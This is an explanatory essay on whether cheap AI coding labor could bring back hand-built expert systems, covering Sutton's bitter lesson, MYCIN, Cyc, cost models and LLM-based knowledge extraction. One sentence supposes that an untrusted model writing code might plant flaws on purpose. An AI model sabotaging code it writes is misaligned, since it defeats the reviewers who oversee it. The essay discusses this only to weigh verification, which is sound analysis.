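# Whether cheap AI engineering labor would bring back hand-built and specialized AI systems

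## The bitter lesson, hand-built AI systems and the case for their return

A hand-built AI system follows a method that its developers worked out and wrote down as rules or code. A learned AI system gets its method from training, in which developers supply examples or a way to practice and a computer adjusts the system until it performs well. Hand-built systems peaked commercially in the 1980s. Learned systems have since replaced them in most areas, including speech recognition, computer vision and top-level Go.

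In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton called this history the bitter lesson. He claimed that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run. Some researchers now think AI itself could change this. Hand-built systems need a great deal of skilled engineering, and AI systems can now do much of it. If a shortage of labor held hand-built systems back, some of them might become practical again, and they might be easier to check than the learned systems that replaced them.

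### Explicit, learned and specialized systems

A simple example is the arcade game Breakout, in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A program that plays it needs a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes (the picture on the screen) to what it does (move the paddle left, right or not at all). A programmer can write this policy by hand, with code that finds the ball, computes from its speed and angle where it will come down, and moves the paddle there. The result is an explicit system, one whose behavior comes from code or rules that a person can in principle read, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

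The alternative is to put the policy in a neural network, a mathematical function with anywhere from thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the screen as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs a move. Training sets the weights. In the most common form of training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. The computer repeats these steps many times.

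Breakout has no list of correct moves to learn from, so researchers use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The system plays many games with the score as its reward, and training makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely. The result is a learned system, whose behavior is stored in its weights rather than in a written rule such as "go to where the ball will land". Many working systems combine hand-written code with learned parts. A chess program, for example, may use ordinary code to look ahead through possible moves and a neural network to judge the positions it reaches.

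A specialized system handles one task or domain, while a general model handles many. Specialized systems can be learned rather than hand-built, like a network that radiologists use only for chest X-rays, so more specialized systems would not necessarily mean more hand-built ones.

The engineering labor comes from language models. A language model is a neural network that a developer trains on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to follow instructions, answer questions and write programs. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, describes a coding agent as software that acts as a harness for a language model and extends it with tools. The model can use these tools to write code, run it, read the error messages and test results, and revise, over many steps. Language models are themselves the most successful product of the general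 learning methods that the bitter lesson favors. The proposal is to use them to build the hand-built systems that, according to the lesson, those methods eventually outperform.

### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), who helped found reinforcement learning, argues that most AI researchers have designed their methods as if the available computation were fixed, even though its cost has fallen exponentially for decades. If computation were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

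Sutton grants that a researcher could in principle both build in human knowledge and pursue methods that exploit more computation, but he gives three reasons why few do. Time spent on one approach is lost to the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and building in human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation. Cheap AI labor would ease the shortage of time, but it would not obviously prevent the added complexity.

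He draws his evidence from four histories. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations before choosing a move. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode the special structure of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers first tried hard to avoid search by using human understanding of the game, but that work lost its value once others applied search at scale. Learning by self-play also mattered. A program plays against itself and uses the results to learn a value function, which estimates how good each position is.

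The speech example comes from a competition that DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes (the units of sound in a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and calculate which sequence most probably produced the recording. The statistical methods used much more computation, and they won. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers had looked for edges, generalized cylinders (tube-like solids representing parts of an object) or SIFT features (distinctive points that a hand-designed procedure picks out of an image). Modern networks discard all of this and keep only convolution, which applies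 the same small filter across the whole image, and certain kinds of invariance.

Sutton finds the same pattern in these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and which they find satisfying. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. He argues that space, objects and symmetries are part of an endlessly complex world and should not be written in by hand. He advises researchers to build in only the "meta-methods" that let agents make discoveries for themselves, rather than what people have already discovered.

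Sutton chose the four histories himself, and he does not look for cases that went the other way. He opposes writing the content of human knowledge into a system, but his argument supports hand-written programs that search well. The histories show that this distinction is different from the one between code and neural networks. By his own account, learning played no large role in the 1997 chess program, and programmers wrote its search. The winning method in computer vision kept convolution, which is a human idea about images.

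More recent experience has mostly supported his view. An Econlib essay of February 2026 adds the example of language, where earlier systems used rules informed by linguists, while GPT-3 and its successors use generic designs, vast data and enormous computation. The essay also cautions that energy and data limit scaling, and cites a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale improves average quality but confident errors on seemingly routine cases persist. It argues that human insight still matters, but that people now use it to shape and constrain systems that learn rather than to encode intelligence directly.

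### Knowledge engineering and the expert systems boom

Sutton's examples leave out the expert systems of the 1980s, the largest commercial attempt to put human knowledge into machines. An expert system is a program that applies hand-entered rules and facts about one domain through a general inference procedure. *The Second Wave of AI*, an introductory text, describes a toy diagnosis program in which the user answers questions about symptoms one at a time. If the patient has a fever and a rash of small red bumps, the program reports chickenpox, unless there are also small white spots inside the mouth, in which case it reports measles.

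The inference procedure can work forward from known facts to their consequences, or backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Because the procedure is separate from the rules, it can be reused for medicine, geology or computer assembly with a new set of rules. Writing those rules became an occupation called knowledge engineering.

A Stanford project under Edward Feigenbaum formally introduced expert systems around 1965, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*. Two of the best-known were MYCIN (1972), for medical diagnosis, and XCON (1978), which configured computer orders (Scaruffi, 2018, *Intelligence is not Artificial*). By the 1980s, expert systems had become an industry. Typical estimates put investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for internal use,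 and manufacturers sold special workstations to run them.

Several companies in this period sold expert system "shells", which were inference procedures with no rules inside, but the shells failed commercially. Customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business, since most of the cost lay in acquiring and representing the domain knowledge, and a shell left that work to the buyer. According to Senator, none of these companies exists today.

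The boom ended as users learned the weaknesses of expert systems. The systems were brittle, and their results became unreliable at or beyond the limits of their rules. They had no common sense, handled incomplete or uncertain information badly, and could not learn even though the world they described kept changing. They were also expensive to build and maintain. Many people in the field thought the main obstacle was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts and into rules.

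Senator adds a reason that has little to do with AI. The systems often addressed a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnosed well saved the doctor little time. Large firms also needed AI that worked closely with their databases, which stand-alone expert systems did not.

Research funding became scarcer from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, and attention moved toward methods that could learn knowledge from data. A few long-running projects continued, including Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in formal terms. Rule processing survived as a feature of database software from Oracle and other companies.

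### The argument for a return

The case for bringing hand-built systems back reads this history as partly a story about the price of labor. It has four steps:

1. Hand-built systems lost partly because the engineering to write and maintain them was scarce, slow and expensive.
2. AI systems, and coding agents in particular, make that engineering cheap.
3. Some hand-built systems that were not worth their cost therefore become worth building and owning.
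4. These systems may also be easier to inspect than learned ones, which would be a reason to choose them even where they perform somewhat worse.

Two proposals favor coded AI systems mainly because people could inspect them. In 2023, the researcher Joar Skalse suggested that a neural network nobody understands could write a program that people do understand, and that they could then trust the program without trusting the network. Gédéon and Segerie (2024) argued in *From Deep Learning to Constructability* that "plainly coded" AI systems may soon be feasible and may be safer, though they described their own reasoning as armchair work.

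The economic version of the argument is more recent. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) reported on game-playing and robot-control programs that a coding agent had improved by editing code, without training a neural network. He calls this heuristic learning, where a heuristic is a hand-written rule of thumb. He writes that many heuristics "were not useless; they were simply too expensive to maintain". He compares maintaining expert systems to spinning thread by hand before the Industrial Revolution, which one person can do but which becomes crushing at scale.

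Senator's history partly supports the first premise. Writing and maintaining rules was costly because it took so much labor, and the fate of the shell companies shows how large a share of the total cost this was. The systems' inability to learn may also have been a labor problem, if an agent can now revise the rules each time they fail. But cheap labor would not have made diagnosis a larger part of a doctor's job, and it is unclear how much it would have reduced brittleness. Sutton's essay is a stronger challenge to the premise. If human knowledge holds a system back by making it worse at using computation, then using cheap labor to add more of it would only make the system plateau sooner. The reasons expert knowledge was hard to write down and large rule systems became hard to maintain therefore bear on the first premise.

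Premise 2 is about prices. Willison gives an everyday example from July 2026. Programmers could already work out the undocumented controls of their home devices, but few thought it worth the initial effort and the maintenance, and coding agents have changed that calculation. In another of Willison's examples, the developer Lalit Maganti spent eight years thinking about a set of tools for checking SQLite database code, then built it in three months with AI. Both examples are anecdotes and neither product is an AI system, but both are the kind of small, specialized software the argument depends on.

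The price of AI labor could also rise again. Jack Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter models will make computing power more expensive. Patel reasons that if one H100, a widely used AI chip, could run an AI as capable as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about fifteen times the going rate. This forecast could prove wrong if the supply of chips grows, but it is a reason not to assume that AI labor will stay cheap.

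Even if both of those premises hold, the third step also assumes that some program can do the task well and that a coding agent can find it. Weng doubts this for some tasks, and cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, in pure Python with no neural network. Disputes over performance, failure in unforeseen situations and what code can express also bear on this step, as does the option of a hybrid system. A coding agent that can write a controller can also set up the training of a neural network, so cheap engineering lowers the cost of learned systems too. The outcome depends on whether hand-built or learned systems gain more.

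The inspection premise starts from a common complaint that learned systems are opaque. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) apply Weng's approach to the control of fluid flows in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, and note that the decisions of neural-network policies often remain hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that this opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because developers cannot fully set limits on what the systems do. Weng says that policies written as code can often be explained in plain language.

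People can probably understand the code of a Breakout player, but it is much less clear that anyone could follow a million-line program that no human wrote, even with full access to the code. For safety, a reviewer who does not trust the model that wrote the code must also be able to find flaws that the model put there on purpose.

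## How cheap engineering changes the cost of a hand-built system

The cost of a 1980s expert system included engineering, which AI can now do, and the experts' time. How much cheap engineering helps depends on the size of each part and on what a learned system for the same task would cost.

### A cost comparison

Suppose a company wants a system for one task and plans to use it for T years. It can build an explicit system or train a learned one. Assume for now that both would do the task equally well, which is a large assumption.

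The explicit system takes B hours of engineering to build and m hours a year to maintain, and each hour costs w. The company also pays V for things that do not get cheaper when engineering does, mainly the experts' time and the work of verifying that the system is right. The total is:

explicit system = w(B + mT) + V

The learned system needs computation, which costs K, and data, which costs D. It also needs b hours of engineering over the same T years, to write the training code and keep the system running:

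learned system = K + D + wb

Setting the two totals equal and solving for w gives the break-even price of an engineering hour:

w* = (K + D − V) / (B + mT − b)

The numerator is what the explicit system saves on computation and data (K + D) minus what it costs in experts and verification (V). The denominator is the number of extra engineering hours it needs. If it does need more hours, the explicit system is cheaper whenever an hour of engineering costs less than w*. If V is larger than K + D, w* is negative and no fall in w can make the explicit system cheaper, because even with free engineering the company would pay V for it and only K + D for the learned system.

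In an example with invented numbers, the explicit system takes 100,000 hours to build, or about 50 engineers for a year, and 20,000 hours a year to maintain for five years. Its experts and verification cost $1 million. The learned system takes 10,000 hours of engineering and $5 million of computation and data. The explicit system needs 190,000 more hours of engineering but $4 million less in other spending, so the break-even price of engineering is about $21 an hour.

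| Price of an engineering hour | Explicit system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $21 million | $6 million |
| $21 | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
| $10 | $3 million | $5.1 million |

The break-even price depends heavily on the inputs. If the company keeps the system for ten years with no extra training cost, the price falls to about $14, because maintenance takes another 100,000 hours. If experts and verification cost $3 million, the price falls to about $10.50, and if they cost $5 million, it falls to zero.

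Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, give a similar formula for companies deciding whether to build or buy ordinary software. It lists verification, maintenance and the expected cost of failures separately from the cost of writing the program. Better agents may lower the cost of writing it, but the paper leaves open whether the other costs fall too. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), a report on building a grading application with AI, takes a fairly optimistic view of maintenance, arguing that later changes can stay cheap if the team has strong automatic tests that are themselves cheap to maintain.

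### What an hour of AI engineering costs

The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison quotes, wrote that producing code became "effectively free and instant" in 2025. Finished work costs more than that suggests.

A reasonable round figure for human engineers is $100 an hour. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a report on running coding agents continuously on two production systems, puts the cost of a senior engineer at $12,000 to $25,000 a month including overheads, or roughly $70 to $150 an hour. It reports that its own AI tools cost about $350 a month and produced more than 1,000 accepted code changes in total. The $350 is self-reported and covers only flat-rate subscriptions to the tools, not the pay of the people directing them.

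A better-documented case is Bun, a program for running JavaScript with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used coding agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of an Anthropic model.

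Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. After a trial on three files, he ran about 64 copies of the model at once. One agent translated each file, and two others checked the translation for mistakes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went to getting the program to run and pass its tests.

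The model usage would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $27.50 for each engineering hour replaced. Sumner's own time would add about $2 to that figure, even if he worked twelve hours a day throughout at $100 an hour.

At $27.50 an hour, the explicit system in the example would still cost more than the alternative, at $6.5 million against $5.3 million. The Bun port was also an unusually easy job to give to agents, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite that makes over a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. In the cost model, the team had paid for much of V years earlier. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, mostly where code that looks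 the same in both languages behaves differently. The team has fixed them, and in July Willison confirmed that the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, whose developers used agents to imitate twelve commercial programs, including Photoshop and Word, without original code to translate. The developers produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. According to the project's own roadmaps, the median program is 50% ready for real work.

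The price of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped quickly. On the coding benchmark Aider, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. The trend in the hourly cost of the newest models, as they take on longer tasks, is less clear. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that there is moderate evidence of a steep rise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labor had not increased across successive frontier models, and that the length of task AI can complete kept growing almost as fast when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

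If a human hour costs $100, 1/32 of that is about $3. But the 1/32 figure comes from benchmark tasks, where answers are easy to check. The available estimates run from about $3 to $27.50, a range that includes the example's break-even price of $21.

Supervision also limits how far the price can fall. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a medium-sized feature takes 45 to 90 minutes to specify, not counting the time to review code and fix defects. If each hour of replaced engineering needs only six minutes of supervision from a person paid $100 an hour, w cannot fall below $10 even if the AI is free. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of human developers and AI agents and found that the humans cost more in most scenarios.

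### How much of the saving reaches finished software

AI companies report some of the largest gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI, and the company suspects this is also too high. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a related point about the share of code that AI writes, which nobody knows how to convert into a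 speed-up for engineers.

Independent evidence shows smaller gains in released software than in code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer one year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not.

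Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through a series of stages, such as writing code, reviewing it and releasing it. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI output and human effort is 0.25. A value below 1 means that a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of the other.

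If the supply of code becomes unlimited while human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when code increases by 1%. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is −1/3, so unlimited code would raise output by only 26% if θ = 0.5, and would slightly more than double it even if θ = 0.9.

Some of the hours counted under B and m may therefore behave more like V. Anthropic, for example, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose people must still do a fifth of the engineering hours for both systems in the example, at $100 an hour. This adds $4 million to the cost of the explicit system and only $200,000 to that of the learned one, and the break-even price for the remaining hours falls from $21 to about $1.30 an hour.

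Demirer and colleagues did not measure software that companies build for internal use, which would include many specialized AI systems. Such software does not have to attract customers, so the weak demand in app stores is poor evidence about it. Internal software still needs review and testing.

### The learned system gets cheaper too

So far K and D have stayed fixed while w falls. But the AI labor that writes explicit systems can also improve training code, prepare data and design better neural networks, so K and D should fall too.

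Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. A company with well-optimized code would gain much less.

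AI labor might also reduce the need for good data. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels, using about $18,000 of computation over 800 hours. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is only weak evidence that training will soon need fewer correct labels.

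At $10 an hour, the explicit system costs $3 million and the learned one $5.1 million. If AI labor also cut the learned system's computation and data costs by 42%, from $5 million to $2.9 million, the two systems would cost the same. If engineering were free, the cut would have to be 80%.

Better engineering will not lower all of these costs. Some data, such as records of rare machine faults, has to be collected from the world, and cheap programmers do not make the faults more frequent. An explicit system has a better chance where such data is scarce and experts already know the rules. The formula omits the cost of running the finished system. As Malo and colleagues note, software written with AI need not use AI when it runs, which could matter for a system that makes millions of decisions a day. A rise in chip prices would not clearly favor either trained or hand-built systems, since training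 and coding agents both use chips.

### Skalse's Watson comparison

Joar Skalse made the labor argument when discussing his 2023 proposal that neural networks write readable AI programs. His example was Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, which took a large team of experts four years of intense engineering. Skalse suggested that needing so much work is less of a problem if a fleet of AI engineers can spend 1,000 subjective years on a task over a weekend.

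If a subjective year means one engineer's work for a year, 1,000 of them would cost $55 million at the Bun port's price. Even at $3 an hour, they would cost about $6 million, more than the learned system in the example. The weekend timeline is also doubtful. The Bun port divided easily into 1,448 files, but within about two minutes of starting on all of them, agents were interfering with each other's work through the shared version-control system. A new system is harder to divide because what to build next often depends on how the last version performed. The experts who check it also can't work 1,000 times faster.

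Skalse also said that one could probably match Watson in an afternoon by fine-tuning GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which means training it a little further for the particular task. If he is right, K and D are very small, because the developer of the general model has already paid for most of the training. V would then almost certainly be larger than K + D, and the explicit system would cost more however cheap labor became.

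Skalse's case does not depend on the explicit system being cheaper. He had no example when asked for a task where an expert system would outperform a small trained model, though he thought the main problem with such systems was the labor of creating them rather than poor performance. He would accept somewhat worse performance for a system people can understand, and a buyer might accept a higher price for the same reason. In the invented example, at $27.50 an hour, the buyer would pay about $1.2 million extra for a system people can read.

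## Getting expert knowledge into a program

In the cost comparison, V covers experts' time and verification, which cheap engineering does not make cheaper. V was large for expert systems because of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Knowledge acquisition involves drawing out what the experts know, choosing a form to store it in, writing the rules, settling conflicts, and checking that the finished system gives good answers. AI labor makes some of these jobs much cheaper but barely reduces the cost of others.

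### How MYCIN got its rules

The builders of MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, described these jobs in detail. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, one of their accounts, dates the project's start to about 1972. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had taken up AI, worked with the Stanford physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline and turned what they told him into if-then rules.

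According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another of the builders' accounts, a knowledge engineer begins by helping the expert work out the field's concepts and how they relate. The builders thought this was the hardest part. The engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably inadequate for a program that has to perform well. Once the two had settled on a framework, the rules came fairly quickly. Shortliffe kept the physicians interested by soon showing them what a working program did with the rules from each meeting. A coding agent could show the expert those results while the expert is still in the room.

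How a program stored knowledge also mattered. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, at first stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, so a programmer had to edit the function whenever a new element came up. The team moved such facts into tables separate from the code that used them. MYCIN's developers considered a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, but found it hard to build one for a field as loosely structured as infectious disease. They chose rules partly because Cohen and Axline could follow and criticize a chain of them.

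In the 1974 version of MYCIN, a user typed a rule in near-English. The program translated it into its internal form, then back into English, and asked the user to approve the result. One such rule, RULE200, looks like this in Prolog, a programming language for logic that some newer projects use:

```
identity(Organism, bacteroides, 0.9) :-
    culture_site(Organism, blood),
    gram_stain(Organism, negative),
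    shape(Organism, rod),
    oxygen(Organism, anaerobic),
    entry_point(Organism, gut).
```

In Prolog, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a capitalized word stands for anything that fits. In English, the rule is: "There is strong evidence (0.9) that an organism is bacteroides if it came from a blood culture, is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen, and entered the body through the gut." The 0.9 came from the user, who rated the conclusion 9 on a scale of 1 to 10.

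A language model can write code like this in seconds, but typing in rules was a small part of the job. After the early conceptual work, MYCIN's builders went round a loop of six steps:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes them.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether anything broke.
4. If something did, the engineer discusses it with the expert and returns to step 1.
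5. The expert tries new cases until a problem turns up.
6. If many cases pass without a problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

The builders considered the slowness of this loop a key problem in making an expert system. Coding agents can take over steps 2 and 3 almost entirely. Steps 1, 4 and 5 still need the expert, so projects would be held up waiting for doctors instead of programmers.

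The builders had also hoped that an expert could add a rule without reading the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules, mostly to decide how certain a new one should be, and sometimes they had to understand how the program would use it. Later software compared each new rule with the existing ones and flagged rules that had the same conditions but contradictory conclusions, as well as rules that a more general rule made redundant. An expert still had to decide which of two contradictory rules was wrong.

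The team removed MYCIN's medical rules to make a reusable shell, EMYCIN, which others filled with new knowledge. This shortcut resembles today's use of language models. *Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) describes two of the resulting systems. SACON, which advised engineers on how to set up a structural analysis, had 170 rules. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, had 63, and a third-year medical student supplied its knowledge in a short time. Bennett and Engelmore guessed that an expert could then fill in the details faster, but they had no opportunity to test this. A language model could do what the student did in almost any field. The important question is still whether a good draft saves the expert much time.

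### What MYCIN's test measured

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the program's best-known test, which was unusually careful. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. The ten prescriptions for each case came from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, three less senior Stanford doctors and students, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

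The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, with a best score of 62.5%, and the medical student got 30%. By Yu and colleagues' count, most specialists accepted MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases, the same number as for the doctors who had treated the patients. Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN worked from written summaries rather than in a clinic.

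The ratings also show how much the experts disagreed. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the specialists would have done the same, but the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Anyone who writes a rule for this case has to choose between the two treatments, and more programmers would not resolve the disagreement.

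A program can earn high ratings even though its rules leave out some of what the experts knew. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules linking symptoms to diagnoses condense a model of the disease without stating it. They also omit the strategy behind the order of questions and the reasons that support each rule. Someone who doesn't know why a rule holds can't tell when it stops applying, and will find it harder to modify the system safely.

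### Cyc and the problem of choosing concepts

Cyc, the common-sense project Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a much more ambitious case, and work on it continues. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) revisits Lenat's 1995 question of how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense. Lenat guessed that most applications would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc.

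Chaudhri and colleagues think researchers have still not conclusively answered Lenat. But many of the tasks he wanted Cyc to do, including machine translation, grammar checking and speech understanding, have advanced a long way, largely through neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs (databases of things and the relations between them). Outsiders have had little chance to build on Cyc, because its owners restrict access and the open version contains only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

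Much of the difficulty in this work is choosing concepts. "The bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" use the same verb for different relations, and a formal system has to distinguish them. Somebody must decide how many kinds of containing there are and which facts follow from each. Chaudhri and colleagues attribute some past successes to a few unusually gifted people, such as Pat Hayes and Jerry Hobbs, and want repeatable methods that a larger community could use.

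Writing down common sense was expensive partly because few people could do it well, so cheap AI labor would help only if the AI could also do it well. Chaudhri and colleagues say that language models could contribute but that researchers have barely explored how.

### Asking a language model instead of an expert

In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) tested the most direct way to avoid the interviews, asking a language model for the knowledge and storing its answers as an expert system.

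Their procedure starts with a topic, such as Plato, and two limits. One sets how many related concepts the model may list for each concept, and the other sets how many rounds of expansion to run. A program sends the model a structured prompt, and the model returns related concepts, labeled relations between them and a short explanation of each relation, all in a fixed format. The program then turns these into Prolog facts such as:

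```
written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare).
```

This means "*Hamlet* was written by William Shakespeare". The program keeps the model's explanation beside the fact as a comment. It then queries the model about each new concept in turn until it reaches the limit. Finally, it removes duplicates and checks the syntax. A human expert is supposed to read the finished file and correct it.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 to build knowledge bases of nearly 300 lines on each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. For each model, they drew ten random lines per topic and compared them by hand with encyclopedias and academic sources. Of the 250 lines checked per model, 248 were right for Claude (99.2%) and 249 for GPT-4.1 (99.6%). The researchers do not name the checkers or say whether specialists took part.

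These figures are high partly because the test was easy. For every concept the model lists, the program writes one line declaring it a concept and another linking it to the previous concept. These lines are hard to get wrong, and in a run with ten concepts they would make up about 20 of the roughly 30 lines. The topics are also among the most heavily documented, so the test mainly measured how well the models remember published facts.

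The sample was small for the claims based on it. Garrido-Merchán and Puente use a standard statistical bound to put the Claude version's true accuracy at 90.6% or more, with 95% confidence. They also argue that about 258 checked facts are enough to satisfy a stricter guarantee, but they made an arithmetic error, and their formula, 200 × ln(400,000), gives about 2,580.

They also checked 76 facts automatically against Wikidata, a public database. The check confirmed 36 facts and rejected 26, but manual inspection found that 24 of the rejected facts were correct and that the software had looked up the wrong item, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. The corrected accuracy is 60 out of 62, or 96.8%. This excludes 13 facts that Wikidata did not contain and one that the software could not check. Of the original 76 facts, 60 (79%) were confirmed either automatically or by hand.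 Most of the missing facts are probably true, but a reviewer would still have to look them up.

In a further test, all 25 knowledge bases loaded into a Prolog system and answered a simple query without errors. The query only retrieved the name of a concept, so the test checked whether the files run and did not involve any reasoning.

### The cost of checking

Extracting facts costs very little. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that a run producing about 25,000 facts takes an hour and costs $10.50. At the prices they assume, the cost would be closer to $50, which is still low.

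Suppose an expert needs one minute to check each fact and costs $100 an hour. Checking 25,000 facts would take about 417 hours and cost nearly $42,000. If 0.8% of the facts are wrong, as in the Claude sample, the file contains about 200 errors, and the expert has to read all of it to find them. A company could check a random sample instead, but this would only estimate the number of errors and leave most of them in place, which may be fine for a guide to Plato but is harder to accept for drug doses.

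A second model can do some of the checking, and automatic comparison with trusted databases can do more. Both should considerably reduce the time the expert spends. But models trained on the same texts may make the same mistakes, and the Wikidata test shows that even a simple comparison can produce many false alarms that someone has to sort out.

Most of what the procedure extracts is also simpler than RULE200. It stores facts and links between pairs of concepts, including links labeled "implies" and "causes". Prolog treats such a link as another stored fact and can infer nothing from it unless somebody writes a rule that uses it. RULE200 combines five conditions with a degree of certainty, and the skill lies in knowing which conditions to combine. A model's high score on facts about authors and birth years is weak evidence that it can supply rules like that.

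### Ontologies and shared knowledge

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, like the framework that MYCIN's builders struggled to set up with their experts. In *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Le, Abel and Gouspillou (2026) used language models to build one that describes vehicle buyers' needs and circumstances. They name familiar obstacles to building ontologies by hand: experts and engineers must work closely together, revision is laborious, and large ontologies develop gaps and inconsistencies. It also takes a lot of effort to document an ontology, write test cases and check that it can answer the questions it should.

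Le and colleagues work in short cycles of planning, design, building and evaluation, with the model drafting material in each. They report much faster construction and better consistency. Their evidence is one case study in a commercial field, and one of the three researchers works for a vehicle-information company. The result is plausible for documentation and test cases, which language models write well. In vehicle sales, moreover, a wrong category does little harm and ordinary people already know most of the vocabulary.

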